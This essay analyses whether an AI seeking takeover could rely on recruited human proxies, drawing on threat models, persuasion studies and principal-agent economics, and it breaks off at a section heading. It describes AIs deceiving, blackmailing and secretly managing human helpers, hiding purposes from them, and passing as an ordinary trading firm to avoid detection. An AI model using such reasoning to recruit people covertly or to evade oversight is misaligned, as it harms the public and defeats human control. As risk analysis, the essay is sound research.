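# Whether managing recruited people requires the organizational competence it is meant to replace

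## What recruiting people is supposed to spare an AI

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence, a takeover is an event in which an AI system or group of systems gains control that humans can no longer reverse. These systems are mostly programs running on servers. They can write, calculate, send messages and move money, but they need someone else to sign for a delivery, swap a dead power supply or carry a rifle. Writers on takeover usually answer that an AI could hire, persuade, deceive or coerce people to do such tasks. A person recruited in any of these ways who carries out a task for an AI is a human proxy. An unwitting proxy is one who does not know whom or what the task serves.

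A takeover needs many people doing many things in a workable order for months or years, while some of them quit and some of them lie. Organizational competence is the ability to get a long project done through many people by planning, logistics, monitoring and error correction. Companies and armies vary widely in how much of it they have. An AI that recruits people may not need this competence itself, because the people bring their own. Or the AI may end up managing them and need it as much as any other manager would.

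### Why a program on a server would need people

The question would not matter if robots were good enough, but at the end of 2026 they are still some way off. Money is not the obstacle, as the title of Lichtenberg's *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year* (2026) shows. The robot makers he interviewed said a lack of data had left physical AI "a thousand percent" behind digital AI. Stanford's AI Index, a survey of the field, found that robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, according to Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026). Nearly all the visible progress in AI has been in work that a person could do on a computer, as Newman wrote in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (2026). Many of the humanoids on show are controlled by a person, according to Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense in *Robots pour cocktails and run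 marathons, but still can't multitask*. When the home robot Neo was launched, someone was steering it from off to one side.

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research group on the safety of physical AI, slightly overstate the case when they write that digital intelligence "acts on the physical world only through human hands". Language models already run instruments in some laboratories. But Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, their review of the evidence on AI agents, that the models do this with a prescribed goal, a fixed set of tools and experts close by.

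An AI also needs people to keep it running. Its electricity comes from a grid that humans run and repair. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the graphics chips it computes on last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Much of the skill in that chain is tacit knowledge, which engineers have not written down and newcomers learn by working beside them. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that tests AI models, uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems joined to enough mines, factories and robots that they need no cognitive or physical input from people. Any AI short of that needs human workers, whether or not they are willing.

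So recruitment comes up often in the literature. *Resources for Chapter 6*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, lists the threat from an AI "stuck inside a computer" among the questions the book addresses. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, describes AIs recruiting human allies who rent property and servers for them. According to the legal paper *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), an AI agent that hires people gains every physical ability a human has, from driving a car to moving objects.

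Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research institute RAND, reached a similar conclusion. His team set out to show that AI could not drive humanity extinct, but was unable to rule it out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that an AI would need four things: the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade humans to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to carry on once humans were gone. Takeover is less demanding than extinction, so it may not require all four. Still, it is striking that the list names persuasion separately but not management. Either the team considered management part of controlling physical systems, or it assumed that people, once persuaded, would manage themselves.

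The shortest defence of that assumption compares the AI with a dictator. *Memetic Judo #2*, a collection of replies to sceptics, credits Karl von Wendt with the argument that if an AI could not change the world without a body, neither could a dictator, who cannot invade a country on his own. This answers the worry about bodies. But a dictator typically takes over an existing set of ministries, a general staff and a payroll office, and he still has to keep the people in them obedient. The comparison does not show how much of the dictator's work an AI could skip.

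### A server room in twenty steps

Suppose an AI wants to fit out a rented server room and keep it running for a year, which is a small and harmless project. Setting up the room involves 20 tasks. The AI has to find a room, check the floor and the power supply, agree a lease, insure the place and apply for a larger electrical connection. It then has to hire an electrician, get a distribution panel installed, add backup batteries, order cooling units, have them fitted and put in fire detection. Next it has to order a network line, get it connected, order racks and bolt them down. Finally, it has to order the servers, check them on arrival, mount them, cable them and test the whole room under load. For the next twelve months, it has to deal with clogged filters, failed disks and electricity bills.

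Even the most basic of these jobs still needs people. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* describes the company's September 2026 trials of a finger-like device that presses power buttons, two-armed robots in Iowa that handle cables under human supervision, and an arm on a lift in Ohio that reseats components. Workers there complain that the machines spend too long charging.

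Planning means deciding what has to happen, in what order and with what money. When it fails, servers can arrive in March, three months before there is power to run them. Logistics means getting people, parts and payments to the right place at the right time. When it fails, an electrician can arrive at a site while the panel is still in a depot. Monitoring means finding out what people have actually done. Without it, the AI can pay for a fire alarm because of a photograph taken in another building. Error correction means fixing a fault before it spoils later work. Without it, a cooling unit that everybody knows is dripping on the racks in May can still be dripping in September.

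A little arithmetic shows how much the last two matter. Zhu and Cai give the formula for an AI agent that must succeed *k* times running: if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the errors are independent, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Apply it to the room. If each of the twenty steps goes right 95% of the time, all twenty go right only about 36% of the time. Now let the manager catch nine faults in ten and have each faulty step done over once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then comes out right with probability

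0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.993,

and the whole project comes off about 86% of the time. A manager who catches only half the faults gets 59%. The workers are equally skilled in all three cases. Real steps are not independent, of course (a floor too weak for the racks ruins nearly everything after it), so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

### Four ways of using people

How much of this work stays with the AI depends on what sort of help it gets.

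The smallest unit of recruitment is the errand, a single task after which the person owes nothing further. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) recounts the best-known case, a test OpenAI reported in 2023 in which a model used and deceived a human helper to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. Errands are now easy to buy. RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents hire people, opened in February 2026 and reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026).

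A standing employee stays on from one task to the next, and so remembers where the spare fuses are. A hired manager or contractor takes responsibility for a result and finds, directs and pays other people to reach it. The largest unit is a whole existing organization, such as a company, a ministry or an army, which the AI comes to steer through its owners, its leaders or the systems its staff rely on. For the server room, the work left to the AI looks roughly like this:

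| Way of using people | Planning | Logistics | Monitoring | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single errands | All twenty steps and their order | Every order, appointment and payment | Proof of completion for each errand | Tracing each fault and briefing someone new to fix it |
| Standing employee | The sequence, the budget and the employee's priorities | Orders and payments; the employee takes deliveries | The employee's reports, checked against invoices and sensor readings | Large faults; the employee handles small ones |
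| Hired manager or contractor | A description of the finished room, a price and a deadline | Paying the manager | Whether the room works and whether the manager is honest | Disputing the work or replacing the manager |
| Whole existing organization | The aim, and how the room fits the AI's other projects | Almost nothing | Whether the leadership still serves the aim | Stepping in when the leadership drifts or rebels |

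An AI that recruits people for errands keeps all four functions and takes on extra chores. Zhu and Cai found no general protocol, as of August 2026, that would let an AI agent recruit and pay people for arbitrary work across institutions, and prioritize and check that work. They note that hiring through a marketplace raises questions of consent, identity, jurisdiction, forged evidence, disputes and spending limits. An AI that built its room out of twenty errands would have to deal with those questions up to twenty times.

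Further down the table, the AI has less work to do, but each remaining judgment matters more. The AI loses one errand if an errand-runner is dishonest, but it can lose the room if a contractor is. The table also leaves out the work of gaining control of an organization, which for an army might be most of the job.

Secrecy also complicates the lower rows. The server room has an innocent purpose, so the contractor can ask what it is for and notice that the cooling is too small for that use. An unwitting proxy has been told a false purpose or none, so they cannot make that kind of correction, and the AI would have to notice the undersized cooling itself.

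### Three possible answers

The removal claim is that human proxies bring enough competence that the AI does not need its own. An AI that could never have carried out the twenty steps itself would still get its room, because it could write a convincing email, pay an invoice, and leave the rest to a contractor.

The relocation claim is that using human proxies moves the need for organizational competence to the AI as manager rather than removing it. In the strict version, the AI needs as much of this competence as it would without them. An AI that would fail at a project using robot arms would also fail using recruited people, because the hard part was always sequencing the work, coordinating deliveries and checking the results.

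In a looser version of the claim, recruiting people replaces one need for competence with a different one, which might be smaller or larger. The AI no longer has to know how to wire a distribution panel, but it has to tell a good electrician from a bad one, write instructions that a stranger will not misread, and keep people from leaving halfway through. An AI could also be strong on the old skills and weak on the new ones. For example, it could produce a flawless schedule while a contractor steals from it.

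The answer may differ from task to task. The removal claim is much more plausible for a room that hundreds of firms know how to fit out than for a project that no firm has ever carried out.

### Why the order of abilities matters

Suppose AI becomes persuasive before it becomes organizationally competent. The evidence for early persuasion is good. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The models moved people's views on policy 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, and they were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity. Much of the advantage came from the volume of information the models provided. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and message length,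 debaters with extra coaching were as persuasive as the model. But conversations in the first of the experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, so the results are limited evidence that an AI could keep a technician loyal for a year.

It is less certain that organizational competence comes late. Zhu and Cai judge the public evidence much stronger for AI agents that complete bounded episodes than for agents that manage obligations over weeks or months. This is partly because few people have tested agents over such long periods. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts long-term autonomous planning first among the abilities that would have to improve greatly before AI could escape human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists planning and persuasion as separate abilities and rates current levels of such abilities as insufficient for a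 loss of control. Experts disagree about which combination of abilities would be enough, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

If the supposed order is correct and the relocation claim is true, a misaligned AI (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) could reach a stage where it recruits people easily but manages them badly. Its early attempts might then fail in public, for example because an unpaid contractor calls a lawyer or two recruits compare notes. That would give people a warning and some time to act on it. If the removal claim is true, persuasion substitutes for the missing competence, and the first serious attempt could succeed.

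An AI that has to acquire competence might also give itself away while practising. AI Impacts makes this point about physical skills, arguing that it looks much easier to detect an AI manufacturing chips or maintaining its own grid than to detect one lying. This applies only partly to management, because an AI with an ordinary job as a manager could practise openly at work every day.

The hopeful version also depends on the AI acting too soon. An AI that judged its weakness correctly could wait, unless it expected its developers to replace it first. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. People would also have to recognize a failed attempt for what it was, and from the street, a half-fitted server room with the rent three months overdue looks like a start-up that ran out of money.

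## The arguments on both sides in writing on AI takeover

Hardly anyone defends the removal claim explicitly. Writers on AI takeover usually imply it while arguing for something else, and readers have to infer it from what these writers have the recruits do. The relocation claim appears mostly in criticism of the same writers.

### The case for removal

Karnofsky wrote his 2022 post on Cold Takes to show that AI could defeat all of humanity if, for whatever reason, it tried. He leaves superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, out of his main argument. His AI can do anything that a human could do working remotely from a computer, and the danger comes from the number of copies. He assumes that training such a system takes 10<sup>30</sup> computing operations and that running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. The computing power that trained it could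 then supply

10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds ≈ 300 million years

of its work, or about 300 million copies working for a year. The US armed forces, reserves included, are less than a hundredth of that size. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he said one could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI never becomes smarter than a human.

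Most of these copies run on servers in a few places, where people can switch them off. Karnofsky's AIs therefore need an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers and later factories. The AIs recruit human allies by manipulation, deception, blackmail or a sincere promise of better treatment later. They give the allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and buy land. Because the headquarters officially belongs to a human, the authorities would find it hard to detect. Even if humans had kept AI scarce, one escaped copy with a few allies could start small, and from outside it might look like some people renting servers to trade shares. From the headquarters, the AIs then buy more property, build more factories and work with manufacturers, some of them unwitting, to produce robots with hidden back doors. Eventually governments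 hesitate to attack the headquarters, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

The allies in this story do little beyond signing leases, owning things and following instructions for getting rich, while the AIs do the planning. Karnofsky assumes the AI has organizational competence from the start, because an AI that can do any remote job can do the job of a procurement manager or a payroll clerk. So his argument shows how an AI that already had this competence could use people to make up for having no hands and no legal identity. It does not show that recruits spare an AI the need for competence. Both his argument and the relocation claim could be true.

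He also doesn't explain how 300 million workers would become an organization. In a footnote he says that the AIs seem to have many ways to coordinate, such as opening email accounts and emailing each other, but email alone isn't enough to organize even an office of three hundred people.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closer to the removal claim, though they hardly mention people. In "Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization", a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had something better, using existing computers, industrial machines and DNA synthesis laboratories without having to invent them. They also expect it to be easy to run many instances of an AI. They estimate that about 200,000 instances of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any time in August 2025, but add that such fleets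 do not all work in harmony.

A customer of a DNA synthesis laboratory does not have to manage its staff. The customer sends a sequence and a payment, and the laboratory's own managers deal with the shift rota, late chemicals and failed runs. This is the most convincing case for the claim that paying others to do the work removes the need to manage them. The argument covers only what firms already sell. Even then, if a project needs parts from six suppliers, the customer has to make the six deliveries fit together.

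### The case for relocation

Recruits carry out individual steps without knowing the whole plan. In the server room, the electrician and the cooling engineer each understand their own work, but neither knows that the network line takes ten weeks to arrive and should have been ordered on Monday. An ordinary employer can share the plan with the staff, and some of them will then notice the missing order. An AI working in secret has a reason to tell each recruit as little as possible, to limit what any of them could reveal, but the more of the plan it hides, the more it has to manage without their help.

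People also create work that machines do not, such as dealing with forged receipts and replacing those who leave. Secrecy also gets harder as the number of recruits grows, though unwitting proxies have less to report. If each recruit who knows something damaging has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that 50 such recruits all keep quiet for a year is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%. For 200 recruits it is 13%, and for 500 it is below 1%. These figures are only illustrative, because real recruits influence one another and the police ignore many tips.

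The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a concrete version of the best-known complaints of this kind in a comment thread on his newsletter, Understanding AI. He imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked what it would do next. He argued that it could not just hire a workforce and start building factories for killer robots. In most of the developed world a large factory needs a permit, and local officials would want to meet the CEO and hear what the factory was for. Workers with the right skills would guess what they were making, and some of them would tell the government. On an uninhabited Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the US government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops scattered around the world could make small arms but not the heavy equipment a global war requires.

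Most of Lee's argument is about getting caught, though, and even an excellent project manager would need the permit. He gives good reasons to think that a large recruited workforce is a liability, but they don't show that an AI must be a competent manager to use one. Two of his points do bear on competence: somebody has to find enough people with the right skills and realize that the port comes before the factory.

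### Stories that leave out the logistics

A broader objection is that many takeover stories work only because the writer assumes the logistics will work out. Some people worried about takeover have noticed this gap too. In *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, asked readers how an AI could go from an internet-connected computer to controlling substantial physical resources or manufacturing. The institute acknowledged that people can reason a good deal about takeover without a particular picture of how it would happen. It asked what an AI might do if it could not solve protein folding and send an order to a DNA synthesis laboratory.

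In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined tiny factories sprouting from every square metre of the globe and producing nerve gas or mosquito-like robots. Machines that build copies of themselves from whatever is nearby need no supply chain. The AI would then need only a few human proxies to run errands at the beginning, and managing them would be a small job.

Lee doubts that the beginning would be so easy. In Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he argues that such an invention would take years of trial and error and probably machinery as expensive as the machines that make advanced chips. When he put this to Bostrom, Bostrom accepted that it was a challenge but suggested that a smarter designer could work around gaps in its knowledge by picking structures that tolerate them, much as Lego bricks click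 into place without anyone measuring them. If Bostrom is right, the choice between removal and relocation matters much less. Otherwise, the AI would have to spend years managing mines, ports and shift rotas, most of which is left out when a writer says only that it "builds factories".

Defenders of these stories can reply that one can predict who will win without knowing the moves. The chess program Stockfish had a rating of 3545 when Lee wrote, against 2839 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and it would be silly to doubt that Stockfish would win because one could not name the winning move. Lee concedes that a superintelligence might think of something he cannot, but answers that chess has simple rules and both players can see the whole board, while a battle or a company is full of surprises that cannot be calculated in advance. Both arguments seem right to a degree. A sceptic's failure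 to find a route is weak evidence that no route exists, but it is no evidence that a route would be quick.

### Hiring a manager

An AI that lacks the competence to run a project could pay somebody who has it, as people often do. For example, a family who have never built anything can hire a general contractor to extend their kitchen, and the contractor schedules the plasterer.

A family that hires a contractor to redo its kitchen still has to choose a good one, and bad contractors can be hard to spot. A secretive AI would have the same problem and fewer remedies. If the contractor disappears with the deposit, the family can sue or post a bad review. The contractor also has a reason to finish the kitchen, since completed jobs bring in more work. The AI cannot tell a court who the client really is or publicly warn other secretive AIs about a bad contractor. It cannot appeal to a shared goal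 either, because most contractors would call the police if they learned what the goal was. Economists have formal models of what a principal (the one who wants a task done) loses when it cannot observe or enforce the work.

The human ally on Cold Takes solves part of this problem because, as the legal owner of the headquarters, the ally can sign the contract and go to court over it. But the AI then depends on the ally, who could just as legally sell the servers. Apart from threats, the ally's main reason not to sell is future income, since selling would end the supply of trading strategies that paid for the headquarters. Ordinary business partners rely on the same incentive, but it weakens once the ally has enough money to retire.

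How much the AI must know to judge a manager also depends on the work. The AI can easily tell whether a server room works by running on the servers. It would have much more trouble telling whether drones stored in a warehouse will fly on the one day they are needed, and a dishonest manager would know that.

### Learning to manage from text

Managers spend most of the day reading, writing and talking. They draft plans, follow up on invoices, repeat instructions and ask why work is late. An AI could learn to do all this from the same human writing that taught it to persuade, so it would be surprising if it learned to persuade people long before it learned to manage them.

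An AI could also supervise every recruit individually, day and night, by assigning a copy of itself to each one. A human manager in charge of a thousand recruits has about two and a half minutes a week for each. In an interview with Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo describes superintelligences that coach unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. Cotra imagines something similar in Asterisk, with workers wearing cameras on their heads and getting instructions through earpieces.

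Against this, Lee argues in Understanding AI that running an organization depends at least as much on knowledge as on computing power, and that much of this knowledge is in people's heads and private databases. A physics student who has reached the frontier of the subject after 20 textbooks will not get far beyond it by reading another 180. After that, people learn by trying things, as Thomas Edison did when he tested 1,600 materials for a light bulb filament. This is slow and usually takes other people's help. The same could well be true of management. There are many books about leadership, but few people write down how they worked out that a particular foreman was lying.

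Cotra suggests two ways AI could acquire tacit knowledge. Developers could train AI on it directly, because automating skilled work is profitable, or AI could become quick enough at learning from its own attempts. She was discussing chipmaking, but the first route looks stronger for management than for chipmaking. Companies already keep years of emails, complaints and meeting transcripts, and an AI office assistant sees new ones every day.

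The extra copies help less than one might expect. Even with a supervisor for each worker, the AI still has to decide the order in which a thousand jobs should happen, and it now has a thousand supervisors to coordinate. Copies also tend to share blind spots, so a copy that checks another's work may miss the same mistakes, and adding a third will not help much.

If the reply works anyway, and an AI manages people well because it has read so much about management, then that AI has organizational competence. The relocation claim would still be true but no longer reassuring.

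### Workers who correct their instructions

Unlike a robot arm, a recruit can notice a bad instruction and correct it, so the AI does not have to catch every error itself. If an AI tells an electrician to mount a panel on a damp wall, the electrician will probably argue and then mount it on a dry one.

Lee uses the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue the other side. In 1945 Hayek argued that central planning would fail because the knowledge it required was scattered across the economy, and that only a decentralized market would let the "man on the spot" use what he knew. Lee thinks that people who fear an AI takeover make the same mistake as the planners. Yet Hayek's argument is at least as useful to the removal claim, because a buyer in a market, including an AI with money, benefits from what the man on the spot knows without knowing any of it.

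Problems can arise when recruited people do not know what they are helping with, because people correct an instruction toward the purpose they think it has. Often that does no harm, because the cover story and the real purpose require the same thing. A contractor who believes that a server room is for a data-backup firm will still size the cooling properly. But in Karnofsky's example of robots with back doors, a conscientious engineer at the unwitting manufacturer who finds the back door will close it and write a security report, and a better engineer will do so sooner.

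Lee also claims that people will not want to help unless they understand what they are doing and why, which is too strong. A commenter on Understanding AI gave the example of a rogue AI in an Amazon warehouse's software. It could send any product anywhere without the staff noticing, since they already pick and pack items as the software directs. Lee replied that he could not see how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world. The warehouse example still shows that people will do routine work without knowing its purpose, but somebody else designed and debugged that routine. For work that has no established routine, an AI has to either tell its recruits enough to catch its mistakes or make very few mistakes.

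### Projects that need no secrecy

So much of the difficulty of managing recruited people comes from secrecy that an AI might prefer to operate openly. A company that rents servers and trades shares breaks no law, and its staff can know exactly what they do each day. It can sue its contractors, earn a reputation and hire people who want it to do well. These advantages would answer most of the objection to hiring a manager.

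It would also have to put up with what other companies put up with: Lee's permit office, the insurer, the tax inspector and the neighbours who complain about the fans. Whether that would stop it depends on what these people look for. A building inspector checks that the sprinklers work, and does not ask whether the firm's trading profits will one day pay for weapons. A server farm would probably pass, and Karnofsky's headquarters could begin as one. An arms factory is another matter, because there the officials ask about the very thing that the AI wants to hide. (It might instead try to win over an army that already exists.)

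Lee concludes that governments would notice and stop any non-state actor that tried to build a top-tier military, long before it became a global threat. Governments very likely would notice such an attempt. Karnofsky agrees that people could see an AI headquarters gathering resources and behaving badly, but he thinks the full scale of the threat might stay unclear until attacking it had become too dangerous. His doubts are reasonable if the headquarters looks like a trading firm, but much less reasonable once it has started ordering weapons such as artillery.

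Openness also does nothing about ordinary management. An honest start-up with a bad manager still goes bust.

### Some competence or the same competence

The case for relocation starts from a sound premise. To carry out a takeover, an AI has to manage people or find someone who will, and both require some organizational competence. This refutes the strongest form of the removal claim, that the AI needs none.

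The strict relocation claim adds that the AI needs as much competence to manage people as it would need without them. Managing does take some competence, but nothing in the argument shows that it takes as much as doing the job oneself. A couple who hire a wedding planner have to choose the planner, set a budget and notice if the caterer is a fraud, but they do not have to know that the marquee goes up before the tables arrive.

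A little bookkeeping makes the disagreement easier to see. Let *D* be the organizational competence that a project would take if the AI did it with machines alone. Let *S* be the part of this that recruits supply, and *M* the extra competence that managing people takes. With human proxies, the AI then needs roughly

*D* − *S* + *M*.

Competence is not a single number, so this only keeps the arguments in order. Defenders of removal must think that *S* is nearly as large as *D* and that *M* is small, while defenders of strict relocation must think that *S* is no larger than *M*. Hired managers raise *S*, and so do workers who correct their instructions. Fraud, quarrels and defections raise *M*. Secrecy also raises *M*, and it lowers *S* because people who do not know the real purpose make some of their corrections in the wrong direction. The point about learning from text concerns whether the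 AI already has the competence that is left over, and does not affect *S* or *M*.

*S* very likely exceeds *M* in some projects. *S* is large for a server room, but it could be close to zero for a kind of factory that nobody has built.

Running a huge project takes an organization, and a thousand capable strangers are not yet an organization. Another argument for the claim that recruiting people removes the need for organizational competence is tempting but overlooks this. The argument is that people can run huge projects and an AI can recruit people, so an AI can get huge projects run.

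### What would refute each claim

The removal claim could be tested with an AI that persuades well but plans badly, and that has money and skilled people to hire. If the AI kept failing at projects that the same people finished under a good manager, that would be evidence against the claim. The evidence would be stronger if the AI failed even when it could hire that manager, because then it could not even choose the right person to rely on.

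The strict relocation claim would be false if an AI could not complete a project with machines it controlled but could complete it through people, without getting better at planning or checking. An experiment could also weaken the claim if skilled workers produced almost the same results under a weak AI manager as under a strong one.

The looser version, that recruits replace one need for competence with another, is harder to disprove, because a defender can explain any success by saying the AI had the new skills and any failure by saying it lacked them. To test this version, someone would have to name the skills beforehand, such as picking honest contractors or spotting forged receipts, then score several AIs on those skills alone and see whether the scores predicted which of them got their server rooms finished.

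## What the theory of organizations predicts

For nearly ninety years economists have studied what an employer still has to do after hiring someone. They wrote about human employers, and most of their models don't include computers. But the argument about human proxies depends on how much competence recruits supply and how much extra competence it takes to manage them, and the economists' work helps with both.

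### Buying a result or directing the work

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if prices can coordinate an economy without anyone in charge, as economists of his day usually described. In such an economy, a factory owner could buy each task separately on a market, and nobody would need a boss. Coase answered that using a market has costs, because the buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces these with a single agreement, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits.

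Such a contract leaves the details open on purpose. The longer it runs, the less the buyer can specify the work in advance. Someone who needs a year of maintenance for a server room does not know in January which cooling unit will fail in August. A buyer with an employee can decide in August what needs doing, but has to know what to ask for. So an AI that hires employees instead of paying for separate tasks writes fewer contracts but directs more of the work.

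Directing work also gets harder as the amount of work grows. Coase borrowed the phrase "diminishing returns to management" to describe how each extra transaction costs more to organize and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and materials. He expected both problems to get worse when the work is spread over many places, the jobs differ, and prices are likely to change. Recruits in several countries doing unrelated jobs for an unfamiliar project would be hard to manage for at least the first two reasons.

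Coase is just as useful to defenders of the removal claim, though. The economist Frank Knight had written that hardly anyone would guarantee another person payment for a definite result without the power to direct the work. Coase replied that contractors do a large proportion of jobs for a guaranteed payment and without such direction. Clients can also buy judgment, as every business does when it pays advisers, and Coase could imagine an economy in which people bought all their knowledge as they needed it. In the Lancashire cotton industry of his time, a weaver could rent power and floor space and get looms and yarn on credit.

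On this account, an AI has little need to direct the people it hires if it can describe the result it wants beforehand and recognize it on delivery. It can do both fairly well for a working server room, but neither for a year of good maintenance.

### Paying for effort that nobody sees

Recognizing good work is harder when several people share it. In 1972 the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck. Nobody can tell from the loaded truck how hard each man lifted, so each has a reason to leave more of the weight to the other. Their remedy was a specialist who watches the team, can change its membership and pay, and keeps whatever is left after wages, which gives the specialist a reason to keep watching. Economists later rejected this as an explanation of why firms exist, as Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask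 Principal-Agent Analyses*, and came to prefer theories about assets tied to one trading partner and the bargaining that follows. The difficulty of judging each person's effort in shared work remained.

Economists use the term moral hazard for the problem that a worker whose effort cannot be seen may not make it. The simplest version takes one line of algebra. Suppose that effort costs the worker *c*, in time or tiredness, and raises the chance of success from *p* to *P*. The principal cannot see the effort and pays a bonus *b* if the job succeeds. A worker who makes the effort can expect *bP* − *c*, and one who does not can expect *bp*. Effort is therefore worthwhile for the worker only if

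*b* ≥ *c* / (*P* − *p*).

With *c* = $50, *P* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.4, the bonus must be at least $100. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim, 2025) derives a condition of the same form for each member of a team.

Now suppose that the principal judges success correctly only 75% of the time and otherwise gets it backwards. A diligent worker then collects the bonus with probability

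(0.9 × 0.75) + (0.1 × 0.25) = 0.70,

and a careless one with probability

(0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.25) = 0.45.

Effort now raises the worker's chance of a bonus by only 0.25 instead of 0.5, so the bonus has to double to $200. At 50% accuracy the principal is only guessing, so no bonus is large enough.

The average payment for the same $50 of effort rises from $90 with a perfect judge to $140 with a judge who is right three times in four, so fewer jobs are worth doing properly. Effort adds 0.5 to the chance of success, so it is worth paying for if success is worth more than $180 to the perfect judge, or more than $280 to the poor one. For a job worth $250, the perfect judge should pay for diligence, while the poor judge does better to offer no bonus and accept a 40% success rate. The same electrician would therefore work carefully only for the perfect judge. On average the perfect judge comes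 out $135 ahead on this job and the poor judge $100, so the poor judge should spend at most $35 per job on inspections and sensors that would make their judgment perfect.

The worker also has to believe that the bonus will come. If recruits expect an anonymous client to pay only half the bonuses it owes, the $200 bonus has to double again to $400. A registered company can reduce this doubt because its workers know where to sue it.

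*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) works out the more general case of a worker who dislikes risk. A flat wage protects the worker from bad luck but gives no reason to try, while pay that depends on the outcome rewards effort but makes the worker carry a risk that the principal could often bear more easily. The best contract is a compromise, and under Holmstrom's assumptions it is always worse than what the two could have agreed if the effort had been visible. In his numerical example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine can be expected to run before it breaks down. When the principal cannot see that effort, the repairman puts in half as much even under the best contract, so the machine runs half as long on average.

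He also showed that any additional information about effort, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. For example, a blurry photograph of a distribution panel is useful if careful work changes what the photograph shows. This gives the relocation claim some support, because monitoring remains valuable even when the principal already sees the final result.

Harris and Raviv (1979) found an important exception, which is that monitoring effort brings no gain when the worker is indifferent to risk. In the electrician's case, a principal that judges the work imperfectly pays $140 on average for $50 of effort, so the worker comes out $90 ahead. If the principal asks for a $90 deposit before the job, its average cost falls to $50, the same as if it could observe effort perfectly, and the worker still has the same reason to make the effort. A fixed-price contract with a large contractor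 works in roughly this way, because the contractor can absorb losses on individual jobs. The arrangement is much less useful with a recruit who does not have $90 to spare. It is also awkward for an anonymous client, since asking strangers on the internet for a deposit before they can start work is a well-known fraud.

### Getting only what one measures

Most jobs have several parts, and a bonus for one part draws attention away from the others. Holmstrom and Milgrom introduce the problem with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and would drill the basic skills on the test instead. In 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students the test answers in order to improve her own rating.

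In their model, a worker divides a limited supply of attention among several tasks. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonuses on the others should be. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus, even though the employer can measure part of the work well and the worker would respond strongly to a bonus. If an AI pays its electrician for each rack connected, the racks will get connected, but some of the connections may be loose and overheat in the winter.

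A fixed wage has to be combined with other instruments, and Holmström and Milgrom discuss several. Employers can restrict what else the worker does on company time, or make one person responsible for each task. They can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person with strong bonuses and the rest to another with weaker ones. Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, describes how his own thinking moved from models narrowly about pay to ones in which firms rely heavily on other instruments.

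An AI that hires at a distance has fewer of these instruments. It cannot easily tell whether its technician spends the afternoon working for someone else. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that people who work from home will depend more on performance pay, and remote recruits are in a similar position. But performance pay works badly when quality is hard to measure. Remote recruits are therefore well suited to delivering forty servers but poorly suited to keeping a room in good condition for three years. Sorting tasks by how easy they are to measure would still help, but the AI would need some knowledge of the work to do it.

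Another solution is to let the worker own the asset. In the model, a worker who owns an asset and its future returns has a reason to look after it, so the principal can safely offer strong bonuses for output as well. This arrangement works best when the worker can tolerate risk and the asset's value is fairly predictable. An AI could let a recruit own the server room and rent capacity from them. The recruit would probably keep the filters clean, but the AI would depend on a landlord who could rent to someone else.

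### Long chains of steps

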